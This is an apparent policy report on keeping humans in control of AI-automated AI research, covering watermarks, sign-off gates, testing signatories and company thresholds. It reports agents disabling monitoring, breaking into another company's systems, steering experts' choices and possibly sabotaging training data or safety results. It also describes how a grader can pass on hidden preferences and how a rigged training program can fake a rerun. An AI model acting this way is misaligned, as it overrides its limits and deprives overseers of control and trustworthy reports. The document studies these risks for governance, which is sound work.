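Two papers from 2026 found that newer watermarks also carry over from training text to the trained model's output. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems. All three watermarks they tried carried over, including Google DeepMind's SynthID. This was an easy test because every solution in the watermarked sets carried the mark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark and detected it in 79% to 81% of texts from models trained on watermarked output.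 It wrongly flagged 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from models trained on unmarked output.

Companies have begun to apply watermarks widely for another reason, legal compliance. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company adopted a version of SynthID to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators among those eligible to use the company's detector, which is in private preview.

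This helps an inspector somewhat, but leaves several gaps. Claude's watermark is weak in short texts, and in code, where few words are interchangeable. A detected mark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Text without a detectable mark may still come from Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether text it generates internally to train a successor will carry the mark. A company could also show a trace of its own watermark because it downloaded web pages that its customers wrote with its model. A company that intended to cheat would switch off the watermark before generating the training text.

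Grades are harder to trace than text because a model that only scores the successor's answers adds none of its own writing to the training data. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) created a trace by giving the grader a hidden preference, such as for one of two ways to structure a program. The grader raised or lowered the scores of good enough answers by 5% of the scale. The trained models picked up the preference, and a test of their answers identified all eight models trained this way and none of 40 comparison models from other families.

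An ordinary grader has no such mark, so an inspector would have to rely on the company's logs or require the company to bias its graders on purpose. The experiment is also worrying because a grader passed on a preference through scores alone, and someone who read the answers and found them correct would have had no reason to object.

### Detectors and a billion documents

Some software is designed to recognise AI writing without a key, by its phrasing and other patterns. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. In the company's own evaluation, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Even a much more accurate detector makes many mistakes on a corpus the size of a training set.

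The table shows a corpus of a billion documents and a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of the AI-written ones.

| AI-written share | Human documents wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 100 | 45 million | 9.5 million | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 0.9 million | 10 million | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 million | 0.1 million | 10% |

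The second row could describe a company that has already removed most AI writing. It would have nearly 11 million flagged documents, over 90% of them written by people. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about 90 years of full-time work.

An inspector could instead use the detector on a sample to estimate what share of the documents is AI-written. If the detector flags 5.45% of the documents and the error rates are those in the first row, the true share is about 5%. In the second row, the detector flags 1.09% of the documents, but it would flag about the same share with no AI writing if the false-flag rate were 1.1% instead of 1%. The method can therefore reveal a large undeclared use of AI text but not a small one.

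A flag also doesn't show which model wrote the document or whether a person selected it. It is most useful as a reason to look up the document's record.

### Traits that readers can't see

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) suggests that harmful training data may not look harmful, so selecting material by its content could miss it. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal, although its training data never mentioned one.

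The transfer generally failed unless the teacher and the student shared a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers carried a pattern specific to the teacher's weights, not a message that another model or a person could read.

A reviewer could therefore read and approve every item and still let the trait through. This is a problem even for the strictest version of the loop-closure test, in which people select individual items. A content filter wouldn't help either, because the numbers contain nothing to filter out. The record of the source would help if it named both the model that wrote the text and its base model. A company could then use a teacher with a different base model from the student's, or test the student for traits the teacher is known to have.

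Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. With a medium-sized addition, one model's rate of naming wolves rose from 9% to 50%. With a very large one, the rate was only about 10%, and when the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also largely disappeared when they removed the standard instructions the model had seen during training.

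If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a successor whose weights can all change during training is at less risk than Cloud and colleagues' result suggested. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. A preference for wolves is also much easier to measure than an unwanted goal. The evidence justifies recording the base model, which takes almost no effort, but it doesn't justify treating all AI-written training data as contaminated.

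### What companies must disclose

Existing law requires some disclosure of synthetic data, meaning training data that a program or model generated. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers use the template to state whether they generated synthetic data to train the model, or had someone else do so, and which models produced it. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including whether they used synthetic data generation. Explaining what it was for is optional.

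Under these rules, the public can learn that one model's outputs may have been used to train the next, but companies don't have to disclose whether a person selected those outputs. In California, a company could give the same answer whether its staff had read every AI-written explanation or a script had fed ten billion of them into training. California's rule may not cover grades at all, because it defines synthetic data generation as creating artificial data that statistically resembles some original data, and a grade doesn't obviously fit that definition.

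An inspector could still start with the public answers. If a company reports no synthetic data but its model shows a strong trace of the company's own watermark, the company should explain the discrepancy. The rest of the evidence would have to come from confidential records, which a ban would need to require separately.

### Code, settings and ideas

AlphaEvolve sped up the matrix multiplication used to train Gemini without changing the training documents, so examining the data could not have revealed the agent's role. Training settings don't reveal it either, since a learning rate of 0.0003 looks the same whether a researcher or an agent chose it.

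Retraining doesn't help establish who wrote the declared code, because an inspector who reruns it gets matching weights regardless. Somebody also has to read the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a trick in which the "training" program overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data, so a rerun would match perfectly.

Records can trace part of the AI contribution. A company could label each stored code change with the agent session that produced it and the person who accepted it. Each training run's record could include a hash of its settings and a link to the experiments that informed them. The record of a choice between checkpoints could name the evaluations used and whoever made the decision.

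When AI writes most of the code, the record of who accepted a change is more informative than an "AI-written" label. If a manager approved a change but never opened the file that controls how training data is loaded, the log would show that she did little to select it.

Ideas are the hardest AI output to trace. The loop-closure test permits a researcher to adopt a model's suggestion, but a legislator might still want to know how much of a new model's design came from AI. An inspector could list the ten main differences between the new model and the old one, then search design memos and agent transcripts for the first mention of each. The inspector would miss a conversation on a researcher's private account, and could credit an agent with an idea that a researcher had given it in notes she never saved.

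## Human sign-off on training runs and on new weights

A sign-off gate is a point in development that work can't pass without a named person's approval. A company starts large training runs and adopts new weights rarely enough that the approver can answer for each decision. Tracing AI contributions to every document and line of code, by contrast, is laborious, and some contributions leave no trace.

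### A complete sign-off rule

Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to draw up a general list of consequential decisions, so that each company can state which ones it reserves for people. The table adapts their examples and adds the evidence a person might need before signing off.

| Reserved decision | Example | What the signatory needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large run | Training the next full-size model for 60 days | The small experiments behind it, the sources of the data, and who selected the AI-written parts |
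| Continuing from a checkpoint | Resuming a run after a safety alert | The cause of the alert, and samples of the model's behaviour before and after it |
| Promoting weights | Making one checkpoint the base of the next model | Scores on tests that played no part in picking the checkpoint, and the scores of the rejected ones |
| Deploying a model internally | Letting the new model power the company's research agents | What those agents could reach, and how often the monitors catch planted misbehaviour |
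| Weakening oversight | Switching off a monitor that slows down a cluster | What the monitor caught in the past month, and who wants it off |

Internal deployment is one kind of weight promotion, but it needs its own row because a model can start working on its successor without being released outside the company. Weakening oversight uses no computing power, so a rule that covered only decisions using a lot of computing power would not apply to it.

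At least two people should sign off on each large training run. One should be the head of the run, who knows most about it but also wants it to go ahead, so another should be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it. A proposal that nobody has read should wait rather than be approved by default. The software that allocates the cluster can enforce these rules by rejecting any large job that lacks both signatures, provided that AI agents can't sign on anyone's behalf.

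The right to refuse sign-off means little if refusing ends a career, or if a manager can take the proposal to a more compliant colleague. The rule could therefore forbid penalties for refusing and allow only the board to overrule a refusal, and only in writing. Anyone who resubmits a refused proposal would have to attach the earlier refusal and explain what has changed.

### How the gates serve both tests

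For large runs, human sign-off before the run starts satisfies the experiment-choice test, because a person selects each run and the record names that person. Agents may still choose the smaller experiments that lead up to a large run, and those need a separate rule.

Requiring human sign-off on training runs also helps with the loop-closure test. AI outputs can reach a successor model by many routes, and an inspector can't be sure of having found them all. But every route leads into a training run, which can't start until a person signs off, so that person has a chance to stop even material that came by an undiscovered route.

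However, the signatory can only accept or reject the whole run, so her approval does very little to select what goes into it. Her file therefore has to include the earlier human decisions on batches of data, filtering rules and graders. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts and their grades also enter training after she has signed. Requiring human approval to continue from a checkpoint lets someone inspect that material at intervals, such as weekly. By then the material has already changed the weights, but the company can go back to the last checkpoint that a person approved.

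### What meaningful approval requires

The Beijing statement of 2024 demanded human approval without defining it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, notes that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". Its first recommendation comes close to a definition. Under that recommendation, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and how they conclude that the systems are safe. They should also not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

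The second condition follows from the kinds of sabotage that Clymer and colleagues consider plausible. Agents with unwanted goals could plant those goals in synthetic training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour when they evaluate another model. A signatory who read only the agents' summary of the results might not detect any of this.

The second recommendation is that developers should be able to detect agents misusing computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorized training run. Without that ability, a company can't know whether every large run had human sign-off. The other two recommendations are to tell the home government quickly about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and to protect critical software from theft by people or AI systems.

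Clymer and colleagues want the first two measures in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. They define that point as when going without agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. On the simplest reading of METR's estimate for Anthropic, losing AI would cut the company's pace of progress from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times, a drop of 40%. Nobody knows how much productivity Anthropic would lose by laying off half of those staff, but it could plausibly be near or past that point.

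The standard of understanding is hard to apply. Clymer and colleagues write that developers should "fully understand" how they build their models, but they don't propose a way to measure this, and perhaps no single person fully understands a leading model's training even when people do all the work. The paper also reports agreement among experts but gives no evidence that the measures would stop sabotage. A drafter could make the standard more concrete by requiring signatories to explain, without AI help, which data is new since the last model, which evaluation would reveal a model that hides its abilities, and what result would make them stop the run.

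### Current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report and any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other developers already create.

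These approvals aren't required for each run, so a large run could start and finish between two reports. If Anthropic deploys a riskier model internally in the meantime, it discusses in its next report whether the decision was reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy doesn't list those decisions.

Under the policy, employees can report a possible breach anonymously to any of several recipients, including a board member if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, so many people could notice a problem. But reporting a breach is different from refusing to sign an approval, and the approval procedure doesn't provide for disagreement between the two signers.

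Anthropic may add more human sign-offs. In its October filing for a share offering, the company warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). It also told investors that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be hard to detect or fix, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Pistillo and colleagues report from the amended filing of 2 November that Anthropic is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its AI R&D. The company hasn't said which decisions, and the filing doesn't commit it to introducing such reviews.

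OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, comes closer to a full sign-off rule. It states that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI.

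OpenAI's guidelines specify who signs off on a training run and what they see, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

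The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, so they may not apply to the initial large run on text, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. The people with a veto are all senior staff at a company that is competing to release the next model. However, in August OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller ones had produced more evidence of safety, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It did so after its agents had broken into another company's systems, so the delay is weaker evidence that its leaders would veto a run when nothing had gone wrong.

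OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the internal review is. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases".

### How many proposals people can read

Ten signatories who each work 40 hours a week and spend 30 minutes on each proposal can review 800 proposals a week. If agents propose 10,000 experiments a week, the company needs 125 signatories to review them at that pace, or the ten can spend only 2.4 minutes on each.

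A size threshold can solve this if a few large runs use most of the computing power, as they do at the hypothetical laboratory below. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

| Chip-hours per run | Runs a week | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900,000 |
| 20,000 | 95 | 1.9 million |
| 1 million | 5 | 5 million |

With a threshold of 1,000 chip-hours, the signatories would receive 1,000 proposals a week, 200 more than they can clear. Raising the threshold to 20,000 would leave 100 proposals, 1% of the runs but 87% of the computing power. The ten signatories could then spend four hours on each proposal. If each proposal needed three readers, each reader would still have an hour and 20 minutes for it.

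A company could avoid the threshold by splitting a run into smaller ones. Twenty runs of 1,000 chip-hours, each continuing from the last one's checkpoint, amount to one run of 20,000. The rule should therefore count all the computing power used since the last checkpoint that a person approved. Some small runs also matter a great deal, such as one that retrains the grader for all the large runs. A person should have to sign off on any new grader, however small the run that trained it.

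Safety review at Anthropic has a similar capacity problem. Monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them. At 30 minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would take 1,250 people working full-time, so Anthropic has AI filter and summarize the transcripts and pass a few on to people. A company with too many proposals could do the same, but AI would then decide which proposals the signatories saw.

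Pistillo and colleagues point out that these figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and only monitoring done after the agents have acted. A flag means a monitor marked something as potentially harmful, which may be a false alarm. The figures also don't show how carefully people examine a large run before it starts.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate that at 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from a single incident could take years to clear, although they concede that staff could work faster in an emergency. A backlog of proposals awaiting approval is less dangerous, because a proposal does nothing while it waits, whereas a flagged agent may keep working. Help Net Security reports that when a monitor at OpenAI flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

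### Approval without judgement

Even a signatory who has four hours to review a complete file may approve whatever the agents recommend. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision, which depends largely on who has the information. A manager who knows less than her subordinate often does best to accept his proposal, if their interests are similar enough. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency, both common in AI laboratories, shift real authority further towards the subordinate.

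Suppose a signatory must choose among three checkpoints, and the agents recommend the second. If she studies one such decision in five closely enough to form her own opinion and accepts the agents' recommendation in the other four, the agents have real authority over those four. This is efficient if the agents are competent and pursue the company's goals. But a ban would require her signature partly because nobody can yet verify what goals agents pursue. Her occasional reviews may still help if the agents can't predict which decisions she will study.

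Pistillo and colleagues cite *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026), a trial of how AI agents influence experts' judgement calls in research. The researchers secretly assigned each participant's agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not give the number of participants or how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent's influence.

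How alarming 86% is depends on that baseline. If there were two options and the researchers picked the favoured one at random, people would have chosen it half the time without the agents. An increase from 50% to 86% would mean that the agents changed 72% of the choices that would have gone the other way. If the favoured option was usually the better one and people would have chosen it 80% of the time, that share falls to 30%. The trial is a good reason to test signatories, but the 86% alone doesn't measure how strongly agents steer them. A signatory might also think harder about a run costing millions than a participant does about an experiment, though she may have less time.

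A company can partly protect its signatories from the agents' influence by having them write down a provisional decision before they see the agents' recommendation. OpenAI's dissent report could also help because it sets out the case against a run. But if its author uses the same agents to write it, the agents influence both sides of the argument.

### Testing the signatories

Pistillo and colleagues would extend their planted-flaw test to signatories by inserting flawed proposals among the real ones and measuring how often they refuse the flawed ones. The method has precedents in airport screening and in US clinical laboratories, which must test samples whose results the regulator already knows alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions.

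Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed similar tests of their automated reviewers. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, planted failures in records of agents' work to see which ones the reviewers would miss. But Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

An inspector might test a gate by submitting a proposal to promote a checkpoint and leaving a failed evaluation out of the file. The proposal would arrive through the usual channel with a confident recommendation from an agent. If a signatory approved it, the inspector would withdraw it before the company could act. Reviewing 20 planted proposals a week, at 30 minutes each, would take 10 of the 400 hours the ten signatories have between them.

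One week's result would be imprecise. If the signatories refused 18 of the 20, their true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To measure a rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, the inspector would need roughly 140 planted proposals, or seven weeks' worth. That is feasible for a company with hundreds of proposals a week. But a company may promote a flagship model's weights only a few times a year, and signatories would soon notice if most promotion proposals were fake.

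The inspector also has to count refusals of sound proposals, since a signatory who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the flawed ones. Signatories should give their reasons, because one who turns down a flawed proposal for looking too expensive hasn't found the flaw.

Even a high score on a test with planted flaws leaves some doubt. Signatories may be more alert when they suspect a test, and the test covers only the kinds of flaw that the inspector thought to plant. Some flaws may also be harder to recognise than the weapons an airport screener looks for, because a proposal that steers research towards models that are hard to monitor may look reasonable.

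Agents can also steer a choice between several sound options, when a signatory has no reason to refuse any of them. An inspector could test for this by giving two signatories the same three checkpoints and having each signatory's agent recommend a different one. If each signatory usually picked the checkpoint her agent recommended, the agents would have real authority over the choice. The company could then withhold the recommendation until the signatories had compared the evidence for all three themselves.

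## The lines drawn by company policies, bills and treaty drafts

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each set a threshold in their safety policies for AI that does AI research. These thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do or how fast AI is advancing, so a company could let agents choose every experiment and all the training material without necessarily crossing any of them. Official US proposals come closer to measuring human involvement, but they would mainly require companies to disclose it. The drafts that contain prohibitions come from campaigners and researchers.

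### OpenAI's two levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI R&D.

Either of two signs is enough for Critical: an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. The company can confirm the second sign only after the faster pace has lasted that long. If "several months" means four, it would make about 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm that it had crossed the line.

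At High, OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. At Critical for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. That is the strictest consequence in any of the three policies, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

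The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't define a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that would justify continuing. It also points out that in the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation had evaluated, while the model's biological and cyber capabilities had both been tested externally. Independent testing would help, although a tester who sees only the model can't measure how much it speeds up research inside the company.

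These levels may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had just found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It paused a significant number of research workloads related to Astra or to cyber capabilities until they could meet a tougher security standard. A company may therefore respond to a Critical finding by stopping only some of its work.

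### Google DeepMind's two levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) separates speed from capability. A model reaches the acceleration level if the company has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google research team that tries to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost.

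The acceleration level requires that Google has used the model and that progress has sped up as a result, while the automation level requires only that the model could do the work. Even a model that Google leaves idle could therefore reach the automation level. The framework gives no number for "substantially", so people could reasonably disagree about whether a 50% increase in pace counts.

Crossing either line leads first to stronger protection of the model's weights. Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a scale based on work by the research organisation RAND. It reasons that a thief with an automated research team and enough computing power could soon build something much more dangerous. But Google can accept a lower level if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

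The company must then judge, drawing on a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model or uses it internally in a high-risk way. Google DeepMind states that this requirement does not apply to "further development". Google could therefore keep training the model past the automation level without a safety case, if it considered the weights secure enough. A ban on automated research would target that activity, at least where the model was helping to train itself or its successor.

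The framework also has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. This level is closer to the control harm than either research level is, because a model could reach it without speeding up research. Google responds with periodic risk assessments that cover internal use, and adds safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes the new lower levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

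### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, has one threshold for automated R&D. The company crosses it if its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend is likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

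Anthropic's cost condition is looser than Google's. Suppose a research team costs $10 million a year, and agents could do all its work for $40 million. The agents would meet Anthropic's condition but not Google's, since $40 million isn't comparable to $10 million. The same agents might therefore cross one company's line well before the other's.

Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the old rate. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

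| Pace compared with the old rate | Yearly gain in Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.3 | 17-fold |
| 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold |
| 3 | 729-fold |

METR's estimate of 1.9, which it thought could be closer to 1.3 or 3, is too imprecise to show which side of the line the company is on. The answer also depends on the baseline, since Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November the company said it might soon meet its own definition.

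Anthropic admits that its threshold for AI R&D "has proven difficult to operationalize". It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one part for the automation of entry-level research and the other for a dramatic acceleration. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then changed the threshold in April and July.

The July change clarified that Anthropic's speed threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, even when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose scarce chips and harder problems would have halved the pace, but AI doubles it again. Progress continues at the old rate, so Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. That makes sense if the concern is runaway acceleration, but it is a serious omission if the concern is control, because agents could be doing most of the research while the pace stays the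 same.

Anthropic commits to less on crossing the threshold than the term may suggest. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. If its models have crossed the threshold and its public Risk Report omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must assess a fuller version. Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including protection against misuse by a company's own chief executive, but does not promise to adopt them alone.

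Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker. In a close race against less careful companies, it would only "strongly consider" pausing. The first version of the policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company then committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

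Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. The argument has some force, but it also means that the promise is weakest when competition is pushing research fastest, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", so this provision does depend on human involvement. It only requires disclosure, and a company could argue that its research isn't fully autonomous if an employee presses a button before each large run.

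### Why the companies chose capability and speed

Safety policies of this kind grew out of concern about specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which staff can test for before releasing a model. The companies then applied the same format to AI research. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, the risk is measurable.

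Testing a model is easier than finding out who really made thousands of research decisions. Similarly, Anthropic says it is starting with AI R&D and leaving robotics or energy research for later because AI R&D is easier to assess. A company can also measure its own progress directly. Google DeepMind uses data on its own progress because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

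Speed is also one of the harms. When Anthropic introduced its AI R&D threshold, it warned that rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. Faster AI progress could also bring all the other dangers the policy covers sooner.

The companies may also have a commercial reason, although none of them gives one. Thresholds for capability and speed let managers organise research as they like until a model crosses them, whereas a rule that people must choose the experiments would restrict ordinary work from the first day.

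None of the three uses the entry of AI outputs into training as a threshold, and the idea appears only among the safeguards. Google DeepMind includes reviewing training data for signs of tampering in its description of stronger security, and Anthropic plans to search its logs for training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. Both measures might catch a harmful batch of data written by an agent, but neither requires a person to select the data.

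The thresholds in these company policies have little direct legal force. GovAI notes that such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic addresses California's requirements in separate documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and EU law, and its voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently. A company that ignored one of its voluntary thresholds would break a public promise, but a regulator would still have to show that it had broken a law.

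### Bills and official reports in the United States

The bill closest to the subject is about monitoring. Representative George Whitesides announced it on 29 August 2026 as a bipartisan measure to reduce the risk of superintelligent AI "by Monitoring Self-Improving AI Systems", in the words of the press release that Pistillo and colleagues cite. As announced, it is meant to let the government see self-improvement happening. A monitoring law still has to define self-improvement, but a broad definition does less damage there than in a ban. If the definition accidentally covered automated hyperparameter tuning, a monitoring law would make companies file some unnecessary reports, while a ban would make the tuning illegal.

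Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July. It would require companies to have frameworks for managing the risks of leading models, provide for independent verification organisations, and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The 1 September text of Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act had no bill number.

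Pistillo and colleagues list the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act among laws and proposals that recognise the danger of losing control of AI. They find that these laws and proposals mostly don't require companies to disclose specific information about how much of their research they have handed to agents. Under such a law, a company might have to describe its most dangerous models in detail without having to reveal whether people or agents choose its experiments.

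Emergency powers could still have the effect of a ban in a particular case. An official might order a company to stop letting agents run an entire line of research unsupervised, but only if the official found out in time and the statute covered the situation. Companies would also not know in advance how much automation the government would tolerate.

California has gone furthest towards measuring human involvement. On 16 November 2026, its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it proposes requiring companies to report figures on automation levels similar to those Anthropic reports voluntarily. The proposal creates no duty unless legislators act on it, and it doesn't limit how much companies can automate.

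Automation levels suit a reporting rule better than a ban. Suppose a company reports that AI leads 26% of its research, and an inspector puts the figure at 31%. Under a reporting rule, they can publish both numbers and explain the difference. If the law prohibited anything above 30%, the legality of the company's research would depend on a few subjective ratings. Reporting would also give legislators several years of data, if they have that long, before they had to choose a limit.

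Pistillo and colleagues would also have companies report every case in which an agent made a decision that the company had reserved for people. Such cases are easier to define than a percentage because each is a separate event. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If the company had required human approval for weakening oversight, it would have to report the incident even if the agents did no damage.

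They also doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. METR's assessment of Anthropic was planned to include a check of how much computing power went to safety work, but the check was dropped midway through the project. An inspector with legal powers could have insisted on it.

### Proposals that would prohibit

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. The ban covers only trained systems, so it exempts much traditional software, such as hand-written compilers, without requiring anyone to measure autonomy. Code assistants are trained systems, however, so if a researcher accepts an assistant's suggestion for a faster training program, whether the ban applies depends on how directly the assistant must contribute. The proposal would combine the ban with licences for larger models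 based on computing power, which a regulator can check more easily than the origin of a line of code.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as well as research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI applications considered safe.

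The draft's size limit on training runs applies regardless of human involvement. A run above the limit is illegal even if people chose every detail, and using agents doesn't make a smaller run illegal. Inspectors would track chips and check what they are used for, and the draft requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At a realistic 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a prohibited run, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for secretly exceeding the limit.

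The research ban is harder to enforce than the training limit. Karpathy's 700 short runs used roughly 10²⁰ operations if they ran on one H100, about a ten-thousandth of that limit. Inspectors could not tell from chip tracking alone whether a small cluster was being used for harmless experiments or to search for a much more efficient training method. They would need other evidence, such as research records or reports from employees.

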